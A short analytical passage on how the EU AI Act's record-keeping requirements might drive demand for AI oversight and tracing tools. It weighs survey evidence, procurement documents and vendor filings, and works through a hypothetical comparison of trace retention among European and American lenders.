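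In Cleanlab's survey, regulated companies were much more likely than others to plan oversight features, which is some evidence that regulation affects what companies plan to buy. Some of that difference may be unrelated to compliance. A hospital or bank has more to lose from a wrong answer than most companies, and might want a person to approve important decisions even if no law required it.

A procurement document that cites Article 12 of the EU AI Act would be more direct evidence that record-keeping laws create demand, though purchasing departments often list every law that might apply. Datadog and Dynatrace could discuss regulation in their public filings, but that would be the seller's view of why customers buy. It would be better to survey buyers on whether they would cancel if the record-keeping requirement were removed.

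How long companies keep traces may be the most useful thing to watch, because engineers rarely need a six-month-old trace to fix a fault. Suppose the share of European lenders keeping traces for at least six months rose from 50% to 90% by early 2028, while the share among similar American lenders rose from 50% to 65%. The Act would then account for roughly 25 points of the 40-point rise in Europe, if nothing else had affected the two groups differently.
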